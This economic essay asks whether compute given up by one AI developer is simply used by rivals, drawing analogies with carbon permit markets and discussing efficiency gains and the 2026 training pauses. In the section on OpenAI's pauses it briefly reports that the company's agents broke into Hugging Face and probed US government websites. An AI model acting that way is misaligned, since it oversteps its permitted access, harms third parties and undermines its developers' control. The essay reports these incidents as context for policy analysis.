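With a price floor, the government refuses to auction permits below a minimum price. When a cut pushes the market price down to the floor, some permits go unsold, and the supply shrinks. To see how much difference this makes, suppose the government in the two-company example auctions all 120 permits, and A then cuts its emissions from 40 tonnes to 30:

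| Rule | Price after A's cut | B's emissions | Total | Waterbed effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap, no floor | €30 | 90 | 120 | 100% |
| Floor at €45 | €45 | 85 | 115 | 50% |
| Floor at €60 | €60 | 80 | 110 | 0% |

At a price of €45, B still makes every cut that costs less than €45, for a total of 15 tonnes. It therefore buys only 85 permits, and five go unsold. The government has to cancel those five, because if it offers them again when prices recover, B may emit the five tonnes after all. The floor also has to be high enough to affect the price. A floor of €20 would have no effect here, because the price never falls that far.

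Price rules handle announced cuts better than the reserve does. News of a future coal phase-out lowers today's price, and under a price rule a lower price means fewer permits, so supply falls along with demand. For this reason, Perino and colleagues recommend that the EU tie its supply of permits to the price instead of the surplus. Perino had already argued for a minimum price in the University of Hamburg's 2018 interview *Emissions trading*. Other systems already use prices this way, including the joint market of California and Québec, the British market and the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a carbon market run by a group of US states.

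A government that sets a price floor gives up certainty about the quantity of emissions. The floor can only push emissions below the cap, but many systems also release extra permits if the price reaches an upper limit, so a jump in demand can raise the total.

### Buying coal to leave it in the ground

Most of the world's fossil fuel lies outside any binding cap, so when a group of countries burns or mines less of it, the price changes and other countries burn or mine more. To avoid this, the economist Bård Harstad proposed in *Buy Coal!* (2012) that the group buy deposits in other countries and leave them unused.

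The price the group must pay to keep a deposit in the ground depends on how profitable it would be to mine. Suppose coal sells for $60 a tonne. A mine that can produce it for $20 earns $40 a tonne, and its owner will want at least that much to keep it shut. A mine with costs of $58 earns only $2. If the group values the damage from burning a tonne at $50, it can offer the second owner $3 a tonne and both gain. Deposits that would cost $65 a tonne to mine are cheaper still, because nobody would mine them at today's price.

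Buying this whole range of deposits also lets the group cut its own mining without foreign mines making up the difference. Say the group has bought every foreign mine with costs between $55 and $80. Foreign mines with lower costs will produce whether the price is $60 or $75, and those with higher costs will stay shut at either price. If the group mines less and the price rises to $75, foreign output therefore stays the same. Consumers everywhere, including those in countries outside the group, pay the higher price and burn less. In the displacement formula, the purchases have reduced the other suppliers' response to zero. Harstad shows that, under his assumptions, the outcome is as good as if every country had signed an efficient climate treaty.

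The most doubtful of these assumptions is that countries can trade the rights to deposits freely and that the deals will hold. An owner who expects a buyer may threaten to open a mine that would never have been profitable, just to collect the fee. And unlike a cancelled permit, unmined coal still exists, so a later government can take back the mine and reopen it.

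## How does compute differ from a tradable carbon permit?

Retiring a carbon permit lowers emissions because no company can manufacture a replacement. If a developer bought up chips to keep them from its rivals, however, the rivals could order others, and the extra demand would encourage chipmakers to expand. Compute differs from carbon permits in several other ways, some of which give one developer's restraint more effect than an emitter's cut would have under a cap, and some of which give it less.

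### Supply

The EU sets the number of carbon permits by law, and demand affects that number only through mechanisms like the Market Stability Reserve. Nobody sets the number of chips, so manufacturers may build fewer of them if restraint lasts long enough.

Rapid growth weakens this advantage. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is tripling every year. In such a market, a chipmaker that loses one order probably has another waiting, so it has little reason to make fewer chips.

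A one-off cut also matters less over time. If the industry has a million chips and triples its stock every year, 100,000 chips are 10% of the total now but about 1% in two years. A freeze works better because the amount withheld grows. If a developer stays at 100 units of compute instead of tripling each year, it withholds 200 units after one year and 800 after two.

### Storage

A company can bank a carbon permit and use it ten years later, but it can't bank a chip-hour. If a developer leaves 10,000 chips idle throughout January, it loses 7.4 million chip-hours, and it can't run the chips twice as hard in February to get them back. Restraint therefore counts for more with compute than with carbon, where cutting emissions now may only postpone them.

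A developer that leaves a chip idle can still use it later, and it can still spend the money it held back. Postponing spending is therefore a much weaker form of restraint than giving it up. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the amount of computation a dollar buys rises about 1.3-fold a year. A developer that delays $100 million of spending for a year can then buy about 30% more operations with it, and better methods will get more out of each operation.

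Developers can also store what their chips have already produced, such as training data and the results of experiments. Firms in a carbon market respond to news of a tighter cap by emitting less and banking permits. If AI developers cannot bank their allowances, the same news could have the opposite effect, because they would have a reason to do as much research as possible and store the results before the new limit starts.

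### Chips, networks and contracts

Any EU carbon permit can cover any tonne of emissions, and transferring one takes an entry in a registry. Chips differ in speed, memory and location, and a rental contract may restrict who can take them over. Sastry and colleagues note that the chips in an AI cluster usually sit close together because communication over long distances is less efficient. A rival that gets 20,000 chips spread across five sites could use them to serve customers or run many small experiments, but would struggle to use them for one large training run.

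Even the operation is a less standard unit than the tonne. Chips work faster with shorter, less precise numbers, by an amount that depends on the chip. Vladimir Nesov, replying in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong, puts the gain from switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers at about twofold on older Nvidia chips and 4.4-fold on the newer Rubin. A cap measured in operations would have to specify their numerical precision.

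These frictions make restraint more effective by keeping some released compute out of rivals' research, at least until the rivals adapt. They would help less under a shared cap, because a tradable compute allowance would be a legal entitlement, as easy to transfer as a carbon permit, and a rival with suitable chips of its own could use it at once.

### Who holds the compute

A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it, so a waterbed effect of 100% means a cut achieved nothing. A displacement rate of 100% doesn't mean the same for compute, because developers differ in what they can do with the same chips.

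Effective compute is the number of operations multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so it depends on who uses the chips. If efficiency rises sixfold a year and a rival's methods are six months behind the leader's, each operation is worth about 41% as much in the rival's hands. If the leader then gives up 100 units of compute and the rival takes them all, effective compute still falls by 59 units. In the reverse case, 100 units given up by the rival would do as much for the leader as 245 units had done for the rival. Restraint by the most advanced developer therefore reduces total effective compute by more than the displacement rate suggests, and restraint by a laggard may increase it.

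The leading developers are fairly close in capability, which limits this effect among them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. The ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, or roughly four months of progress at the frontier's rate of 0.55 units a year.

A chip that moves from a frontier developer to a company outside the leading group, such as one that uses it to recommend videos, adds nothing to frontier research.

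Developers also differ in their safety practices. If a careful developer's chips go to a careless one that is just as capable, total capability stays the same but the danger may increase, which has no equivalent in a carbon market.

### Adding up and copying

Emissions add up, so two plants that each emit a million tonnes do as much damage as one that emits two million. But capability rises more slowly than compute, roughly with its logarithm, so a developer that halves its compute loses much less than half its capability. The rival that takes over the chips also gains proportionally less capability than compute. Diminishing returns therefore reduce the effects of both restraint and displacement on capability.

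Copying mostly makes restraint less effective. Once a developer has trained a model, it can run as many copies as it has chips for, and if it publishes the model's weights, so can everyone else. Restraint by four developers might achieve little if a fifth publishes the weights of a model as good as any they would have built. Developers also use a lot of compute making the same discoveries separately, so when one stops, the others still make them.

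But copying can also increase the effect of restraint. If rivals build on a developer's published methods, its restraint slows their progress as well as its own. How much it slows them depends on how original the developer is, which its chip count doesn't measure.

### Efficiency

The most important difference is that a carbon cap limits the pollutant, while a compute cap limits an input to AI capability. A steelmaker that halves its emissions per tonne of steel can make twice as much steel with the same permits and the same effect on the climate. A developer that doubles its algorithmic efficiency can do twice as much with the same number of operations, and that added capability is what the regulator wanted the compute cap to prevent.

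Algorithmic efficiency has been rising for as long as anyone has measured it. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that training a program to the accuracy of AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, took 44 times fewer operations by 2019, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months.

Language models are harder to compare because they have so many abilities. Ho and colleagues start from a simple relation between a model's capability C and its training compute F:

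C = k × ln F + b.

Here k determines how much capability additional compute brings, and b measures the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they use three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family the training recipe stays the same while compute varies, so differences in capability come from compute. The average k is 0.168. They then find that b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls by a factor of

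e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

each year.

The estimate is very uncertain, with a full range from no improvement to fiftyfold. The two older Llama families give rates of about five and four, while Llama 3.1 gives 20. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but have no strong reason to exclude it. When they track the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rises to about nine.

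Other approaches give lower estimates. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using public recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data raised efficiency 12-fold and better model designs raised it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 1.9-fold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an algorithmic gain of 3.2-fold a year for running models rather than training them, derived from falling prices for openly available models after adjusting for better hardware.

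These rates imply very different answers to how long a developer needs to make up for a cut. If efficiency rises by a factor g each year and the developer halves its compute, its effective compute after t years is ½ × g^t times the original level. It is back at that level when

t = ln 2 / ln g.

At a sixfold rate this is 0.39 years, or about 4.6 months.

| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Time to offset a halving |
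|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Training image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | 16 months |
| Patel and Han | Training small language models, 2019–2025 | 1.9× | 13 months |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Running open models | 3.2× | 7 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Training, most capable models | 6× | 4.6 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Training, best methods | 9× | 3.8 months |

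The cut still matters after 4.6 months, because without it the developer would have had both the better methods and twice the compute. The developer remains 4.6 months behind where it would have been for as long as it keeps to half the compute. If its compute would otherwise have stayed flat, its effective compute a year after the cut is three times the original level instead of six times.

The calculation also assumes that the cut doesn't slow the discovery of better methods, which is doubtful because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

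labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

In this model, halving research compute slows progress to 73% of its previous pace. Effective compute then grows 3.7-fold a year instead of sixfold, and the developer needs 6.3 months to get back to its old level. A year after the cut, its effective compute is 1.9 times the original level, compared with six times without the cut, and the gap keeps widening. The slowdown could be greater because Tadepalli counts AI agents as labour, and these need chips too. If a cut halved both research compute and labour, the return to the old level would take about nine months.

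Very deep cuts may set a developer back more for another reason. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In a hypothetical example, a method improves efficiency by 10% at 10^20 operations and fourfold at 10^25. A developer would lose little of this benefit by halving its compute, but much of it by cutting compute a thousandfold. The slow progress that Patel and Han measured is consistent with this, since their largest runs used just 10^19 operations.

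### What efficiency does to a cap

Ho and colleagues estimate that, with training compute held constant, better methods would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year. The frontier has been rising by 0.55 units a year. A cap that froze training compute would therefore slow progress by a little under half, if it didn't change the pace of discovery. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability sixfold each year, a limit of 10^26 operations would have to fall to 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two to stop progress entirely. Each reduction would also subject smaller developers to the limit.

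Evidence from Anthropic suggests that this problem already exists. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. A model can now reach the frontier while staying below the threshold in California's SB 53, which is also 10^26 operations.

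Efficiency may also be improving faster than the older estimates suggest. OpenAI has published a record of how well its models predict unseen text, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Larger training runs can also lower this error, so the fall doesn't directly measure efficiency. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that broader measures of capability haven't accelerated as much.

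Falling compute requirements also weaken agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters of chips. backslashN worries that if a frontier model needs fewer than 10^26 operations, clusters too small for inspectors to watch could soon produce dangerous systems. Nesov replies that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more than that, and that what matters is the compute needed for the most dangerous capabilities. Nesov guesses that one of these models, Fable 5.0, needed 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods could match it with a third as many. A training run of that size would still be a large project, but the requirement will keep falling.

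Restraint by a single developer therefore delays gains in capability, and so does a compute cap. A fixed carbon cap can hold emissions at one level indefinitely, but a compute cap has to keep tightening to hold capability steady.

### Does scarcity speed up efficiency gains?

If developers with fewer chips find better methods sooner, a cap would partly defeat its own purpose. The usual example is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that worked under American restrictions on chip exports. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, argue that the restrictions gave Chinese companies a strong incentive to economise. DeepSeek built models that use only some of their parts for each word and store information about the text in compressed form. These models matched the most advanced models at a fraction of the cost.

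DeepSeek is one company, and nobody knows what it would have discovered with more chips. Developers with plenty of compute have become more efficient too. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, mentions Anthropic's small Haiku models alongside DeepSeek as examples of smarter use of limited compute. Bornstein and Bedi themselves report that Google, which faced no export restrictions, reduced its emissions per prompt more than thirtyfold.

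Anthropic's 2026 models fit the scarcity argument particularly poorly. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million H100-hours if the chips reach 40% of their rated speed. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, it would cost $140 million, or less than 2% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. Anthropic needed relatively little compute for the finished models but had a great deal for experiments and other work.

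Scarcity probably pushes researchers towards methods that use less compute, but it also limits them to fewer experiments. In Tadepalli's model, a team that loses half its compute would have to make 37% more progress from each combination of labour and compute to keep its old pace. With a third of its compute, it would need 64% more. A single good idea occasionally provides that much. Sastry and colleagues point out that the inventors of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used about as much data and compute as was already available. But a shortage probably wouldn't produce such ideas reliably, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A shortage is more likely to slow the developer that faces it while changing what it works on.

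The effect on the whole field could still be different, because methods spread. A shortage might push a developer with 100 units of compute to find and publish a method that doubles its efficiency. Rivals with 900 units between them could then use the same method and gain the equivalent of another 900. A developer that holds back voluntarily can avoid this, at least for a while, by keeping such methods to itself.

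### A cap-and-trade scheme for AI

Bornstein and Bedi have proposed an actual permit market for AI, though not to slow AI development. They want companies to use less electricity for each operation, which would reduce emissions and let small, efficient companies earn money by selling spare allowances. Their cap applies to the power that large AI companies use to run models for customers. It excludes training because they consider a cap on all computation for AI development "harsh, unrealistic, and detrimental to state-of-the-art research".

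A public authority would give each company free allowances every year according to the formula

allowances = operations × benchmark × assistance factor.

The benchmark is the power that a reasonably efficient company needs per operation. The assistance factor is normally 1, but the authority could lower it, for example for a company that uses dirty electricity. With a factor of 1 and a benchmark of 0.9 units of power per operation, a company that runs 100 operations receives 90 allowances. If it needs only 80, it can sell or bank the other ten. A competitor that runs the same number of operations but needs 120 allowances must buy 30 more, improve its efficiency, or serve fewer requests.

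Bornstein and Bedi prove that a company runs fewer operations under this scheme than without it. In their model, a company weighs the benefit of more operations against a running cost a for each one. It chooses to run

(k/a)^(1/(k+1))

operations, where k describes how quickly the benefit tapers off. An allowance price of b per operation raises the cost to a + b, so the company runs fewer. With k = 1 and an allowance price three times the running cost, it runs half as many. The number of free allowances doesn't appear in the answer, which means that the proof captures the effect of a price, much as a tax would have. It also covers only a single year. Over several years, a company that runs more operations earns more free allowances, and this weakens its reason to cut back.

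The same feature complicates the waterbed effect. Suppose two equally efficient companies each receive and use 100 allowances, and one cuts its use to 60 and offers the other 40 for sale. If its competitor buys and uses all 40, total use stays at 200, as it would under an ordinary carbon cap. The next year's allowances follow output, so if the benchmark doesn't change, the first company receives 60 and the second 140, again 200 in total. If the competitor can use only ten more, total use and the next year's allocation both fall to 170, although the 30 unsold allowances may return later if the first company banks them. The waterbed effect is complete only when others want everything one company gives up. Under the EU's fixed cap, the permit price would have kept falling until they did.

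None of this applies directly to capabilities research, because a developer that trains less frees no allowances. The scheme could also undermine the kind of restraint Dean and Larsen propose. A developer that moves chips from research to serving customers would need more allowances and might buy them from its rivals. The rivals would then have to serve fewer customers unless they became more efficient, and they would have spare chips that they could still use for training without limit. They would also lose some of the revenue that pays for training, so their research could either increase or decrease.

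## Does the compute one developer gives up reach its rivals?

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed parts of their training in 2026 for safety reasons, but they probably kept the chips and used them for something else. The clearest transfer of a large cluster between frontier developers that year was a commercial deal in which Elon Musk's xAI rented a data centre to Anthropic. Whether chips reach a rival depends on how scarce they are, but it also depends heavily on who controls them and what else that holder can do with them.

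### How fixed supply was in 2026

Compute was scarce for much of 2026. In late March, heavy users of Claude complained of reaching their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that by May the hourly price of renting AI chips had risen about 30% that year. In September, OpenAI paused sign-ups for its $200-a-month plan because it lacked the capacity to serve new subscribers, according to Osmonbekov's *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups* (2026).

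A working AI chip needs a processor, memory, the packaging that joins the two, a place in a data centre and electricity. The scarcest of these limits how many chips can run. Lennart Heim, a compute-policy researcher, told Scientific American that memory was in short supply and that its makers had run out of clean-room space to produce more. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, but its customers wanted even more capacity. It is reluctant to build far ahead of demand because a partly idle factory loses a lot of money. Makers of gas turbines, which power many new data centres, are similarly cautious after a decade in which their industry hardly grew.

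The scarce resources a developer frees depend on how it cuts back. If it cancels an order for chips, it frees memory and factory time. If it moves out of a data centre, it frees power and floor space as well. A rival may need one set of resources much more than the other.

New capacity arrives slowly, though some steps are faster than others. Epoch AI notes that large American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build, while xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. Installation has become quicker. The cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to get delivered chips running in early 2025, but only weeks by the end of that year.

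Supply is even less likely to shrink quickly, because running a chip costs little compared with its rental price. OpenAI's data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and held the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, or 1.1 kilowatts per H100. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity costs about 11 cents an hour per H100. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, the rent would have to fall by about 94% before the cost of electricity alone justified switching it off. Older chips use more power for the same work, so a smaller fall in rent would justify switching them off, but losing one customer during a shortage would not lower rents that far. For chips already installed, displacement is therefore likely to be close to 100%.

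### Do chips sold to China leave fewer for American buyers?

Congress and the chip industry argued over a similar problem in 2025. The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to offer advanced AI chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other "countries of concern". Sellers would also have had to certify that they had no backlog of American orders. The Senate included the measure in its version of the annual defence bill in October, but Congress left it out of the final version in December.

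Supporters of the bill argued that during a shortage, selling a chip to China makes an American company or university wait for one. Nvidia replied that it never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones, and that the bill addressed a problem that didn't exist.

Who is right depends on whether the exported chips use the same scarce inputs as the chips Americans want. Suppose there is enough memory for 100 chips a month. If the Chinese and American versions need the same memory, selling 10 to China leaves 90 for everyone else. If the Chinese version uses an older kind of memory, and the factories that make it have spare capacity, American buyers can still get 100. Nvidia's claim could be true of one product and false of another. The memory shortage Heim described in 2026 makes the claim harder to defend for chips that use the same memory as the newest models. Over several years, however,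 Chinese orders might lead suppliers to expand production.

The backlog test would have been imperfect, because a chipmaker can clear its backlog by raising prices until some American buyers give up, and those buyers would still lack chips.

If an American developer cancelled a chip order, first refusal would also put its American competitors ahead of Chinese buyers for those chips. That would keep the chips away from Chinese developers, but it would not slow progress within the United States.

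### Who uses AI chips

Most AI chips don't belong to OpenAI or its closest competitors, so a chip that one developer gives up will not necessarily go to another frontier developer. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Some were not yet installed. About 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

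Estimating what each developer used is harder. OpenAI has published the power capacity of the data centres it rents, which Epoch AI converted into chips using the power needs of the models OpenAI was likely to have. As a check, it divided OpenAI's reported $16 billion cloud bill for 2025 by plausible rental prices and got a broadly similar number. The other estimates are rougher:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, end of 2025 | Main evidence |
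|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 1.7 million | Published power capacity |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | An OpenAI memo on Anthropic's capacity, and one large Amazon site |
| xAI | 0.6 to 0.7 million | Its data centres in Memphis |
| Google DeepMind and Meta's frontier laboratory, together | about 2.4 million | Roughly half of their parent companies' chips |

These add up to a little under 6 million, or 36% of the 16 million in operation. Epoch AI concludes more cautiously that the five developers probably had less than half of the world's AI compute. Much of the uncertainty comes from Google and Meta, which together owned about a third of the world's AI chips but use much of that capacity for cloud customers and recommendation systems. Other chips run openly available models or serve smaller developers and scientific projects.

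If OpenAI gave up some of its chips and other users took them in proportion to what they already had, the other four developers would receive about 28%. Heim mentions reports that around 60% of leading developers' compute goes to research and development. If the four used the new chips in the same way, about 17% of the released compute would go into rivals' frontier research, little more than half the 30% assumed in the earlier worked example.

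Chips that one developer gives up go to whoever wants more of them, and the fastest-growing developers want more than their current share. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's total grew threefold. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic's is probably growing even faster than OpenAI's. A developer whose compute quadruples adds three times what it started with, while the world adds twice what it started with, so the developer's share of new chips is one and a half times its share of existing ones. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the chips in operation, so at these rates they would take 23% to 30% of the additions. Epoch AI also considers these two the most likely cause of the 2026 rise in rental prices, which suggests that one of them would bid strongly for anything the other released.

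Released compute will become more likely to reach a frontier rival if the leading developers' share of the world's compute keeps growing. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, two leading developers together start with 20% of the world's compute, and their compute grows a third faster than the total each year. Their share reaches 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. Few other users would then be left to absorb the compute that one of them gave up. Epoch AI doesn't expect such growth to last that long without a large acceleration in chip production.

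### Who decides where the chips go

Google and Meta own most of the chips they use. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent theirs, so when they give chips up, the decision about the next user usually falls to a cloud company. Several of these companies supply more than one frontier developer, as Epoch AI's account of their contracts shows, together with Osmonbekov's:

| Supplier | Frontier developers it supplies |
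|---|---|
| Google | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and its own Google DeepMind |
| Amazon | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| CoreWeave | Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta |

If Anthropic returned chips to Amazon, Amazon could reassign them to OpenAI without moving them. If Anthropic returned chips to Google, a direct competitor, Google could keep them for its own models.

The type of chip affects how easily a rival can use the compute. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s at a single Amazon site in Indiana. These were Trainium2 chips, which Amazon designed. Amazon could offer them to any customer, but a developer whose software runs only on Nvidia chips would have to adapt it first. That might take too long to be worthwhile if the chips were available for only six weeks.

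Contracts also discourage developers from giving chips up. Cloud companies often rent out large clusters on take-or-pay terms, so the customer pays for the whole period whether or not it uses the chips. Suppose a developer owes $100 million a month for a cluster until the end of 2028. If it stops a training run and leaves the chips idle, it still owes the full amount. Using them to serve customers and earning $60 million a month would cut its loss to $40 million. It may also be able to sublet the chips if the supplier agrees. Handing them back would make sense only if the supplier waived at least part of the bill.

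Short pauses are therefore unlikely to put many chips on the market. Over several years, the same contracts keep less compute from reaching rivals, because each time one expires, the developer can leave and the supplier can find another customer. A long period of restraint may release far more compute than a short one, although it also gives chipmakers more time to respond by producing less.

In a fast-growing industry, most of the chips that a developer's restraint frees for others may be ones it never owned. If a developer plans to quadruple its compute within a year, three-quarters of the compute it plans to have has yet to arrive. It could freeze its compute at today's level and keep all its current chips, and rivals could then buy the ones it would have ordered. OpenAI's expansion plans include at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, 6 gigawatts of AMD chips and 10 gigawatts of chips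 designed with Broadcom, compared with the 1.9 gigawatts it had in 2025. If OpenAI bought only half of what it plans to, that would matter much more to its rivals than if it paused its use of the compute it already has.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November 2026 to January 2027. The delay was not a response to a particular incident (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The company moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to alignment and other work (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). The delay applied only to pretraining (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January*).

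The movement of staff is better documented than the movement of chips. Some compute probably moved with the employees to alignment research, but 100 people may need far less compute than a frontier pretraining run. Anthropic could also have used the chips for other experiments or to serve its customers, who had been running into usage limits earlier in the year. It probably didn't return chips to its suppliers, because it was still expanding quickly and would have needed them again in January.

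A rough calculation shows how much compute the planned model might have needed. A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million H100-hours. If Anthropic's compute quadrupled during 2026 from the equivalent of one million H100s, it would have reached about four million by the end of the year. Four million H100s provide about 4 billion H100-hours over six weeks, so the run would need less than 2% of the company's compute for that period, and a run ten times as large would need about 17%. The size of the planned model is not public, but even at the upper figure, most of Anthropic's chips would have been used for other work anyway.

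### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has given more detail about its first pause, in the summer of 2026, than about its second. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped some uses of its frontier models inside its research clusters. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Smaller training runs continued, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research and product work did too.

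Some of the compute went to safety work. The newsletter thezvi quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and new monitoring systems. OpenAI had to move work on its forthcoming model, Astra, into more secure environments before resuming it, and it moved safety and alignment work first. Some chips may have stood idle while engineers rebuilt these environments, but rivals still could not use them.

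It is unclear how much compute the safety work used. The new monitoring adds 20% overhead only to the work it covers, and OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total compute that work uses, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out. Other safety tasks were small. Experts told Fortune that the computing for the break-in investigation probably cost $4 million to $15 million. At $2 per H100-hour, that is 2 million to 7.5 million H100-hours. All the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could provide that in less than five hours.

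On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites, and within hours it paused training of its latest models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company promised to resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had stopped selling its $200 plan because demand for Astra exceeded its capacity, so it could use any chips freed by the pause to serve customers. It therefore probably didn't release them to rivals, although this doesn't establish how it used them.

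A developer that keeps its chips can still free compute for rivals by ordering fewer new ones. Suppose OpenAI had been about to rent 50,000 more chips to serve its customers. If a pause in training frees 50,000 of its own, it may cancel the order, and a rival can rent those chips. The result is the same as if OpenAI had given up the training chips. In September this was unlikely, because OpenAI was turning away paying customers and could have used both sets of chips. A developer with enough capacity for all its customers would have more reason to cancel. The accounts that Dean and Larsen propose would show the shift from research to serving customers, but an observer would also need to know what the developer had planned to order.

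### Compute that moved for commercial reasons

OpenAI began closing Sora, its video-generation service, in the spring of 2026, when four million developers a week were using its coding assistant, Codex. OpenAI was short of compute, so it probably reused much of Sora's capacity for Codex or other work of its own, though this is an inference from the timing. Some of the capacity may have gone to training, in which case closing a product would have increased capabilities research.

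Compute did reach a direct competitor when xAI rented its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic. Colossus 1 has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. That was nearly half of xAI's compute at the end of 2025, and it could have increased Anthropic's compute by up to 30% from its level at that time. The deal also includes part of Colossus 1's successor, Colossus 2. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year, which would be about $5.70 per H100-hour if it covered only Colossus 1. The Colossus 2 chips make the real rate lower, but Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may still be paying well above the usual price.

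The lease shows that one frontier developer's chips can be useful to another, even at a very large scale. It is weaker evidence about what happens when a developer slows down for safety reasons. xAI still planned to expand Colossus 2 to the equivalent of 1.4 million H100s, so it was not giving up on frontier AI. It also had no reason to keep its chips from competitors if renting them out paid better. A developer that wants the whole field to slow down would have a reason, and could leave its chips idle or rent them only to companies that do no frontier research, though it might not be willing to turn down billions of dollars a year to do so.

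Anthropic and OpenAI also had an easier time keeping their chips than a typical developer would, because both had customers waiting and both slowed only part of their training. A company with a weaker product might have no profitable use for a cluster it stopped training on. If it needed the money, it would probably try to rent the cluster out, and one of the leading developers might well make the best offer.

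Even the Colossus lease doesn't establish a displacement rate, because Anthropic might have found some of the compute elsewhere. Suppose that without the deal it could have rented 100,000 H100-equivalents from other suppliers. The 300,000 it leased from xAI would then have raised its compute by only 200,000, and the other suppliers' 100,000 would have remained available to other customers. The effect also depends on what xAI would otherwise have done with Colossus 1. If the chips would have stood half idle, renting them out increased the world's total use of compute. If xAI would have used all of them for training, the lease mainly moved research from one company to the other, or reduced the total amount of research if Anthropic used the chips to serve customers.

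Comparing a rival's compute before and after a pause would not reveal the rate either, because the industry is growing so fast. If its compute grows fourfold a year, a developer with the equivalent of four million H100s adds almost 700,000 in six weeks, over twice the size of Colossus 1. An extra 50,000 from a competitor's restraint would be very hard to detect.

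## How much capability does the moved compute produce?

Suppose a rival takes over a developer's chips and uses all of them for capabilities research. Total research compute stays the same, but total progress may change, because doubling a developer's compute less than doubles the pace of its research. Moving chips from a large developer to small ones can therefore speed up the small ones by more than it slows the large one.

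### Diminishing returns

A developer with few chips runs the experiments that look most promising, and with more chips it also runs less promising ones. It can run many experiments at once, but it can't start one that builds on another until the earlier one has produced results. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes a limit on how much research effort a project can use productively at any given time. The limit rises as people find better ways to divide work and combine the results. Anthropic's teams of AI agents, for example, let a single project use more compute at once.

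A common way to describe these returns is

research speed = compute^a.

With a = 1, doubling compute doubles speed. With a = 0.5, speed is the square root of compute, so a developer needs four times the compute to double its speed.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Forethought, 2026), Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute gives about 1.9 times the research speed. This implies that research speed scales with compute to the power of ln 1.9 / ln 3.5, or about 0.51. The estimate is for developers with equally capable AI systems, so it leaves out any further advantage from better ones.

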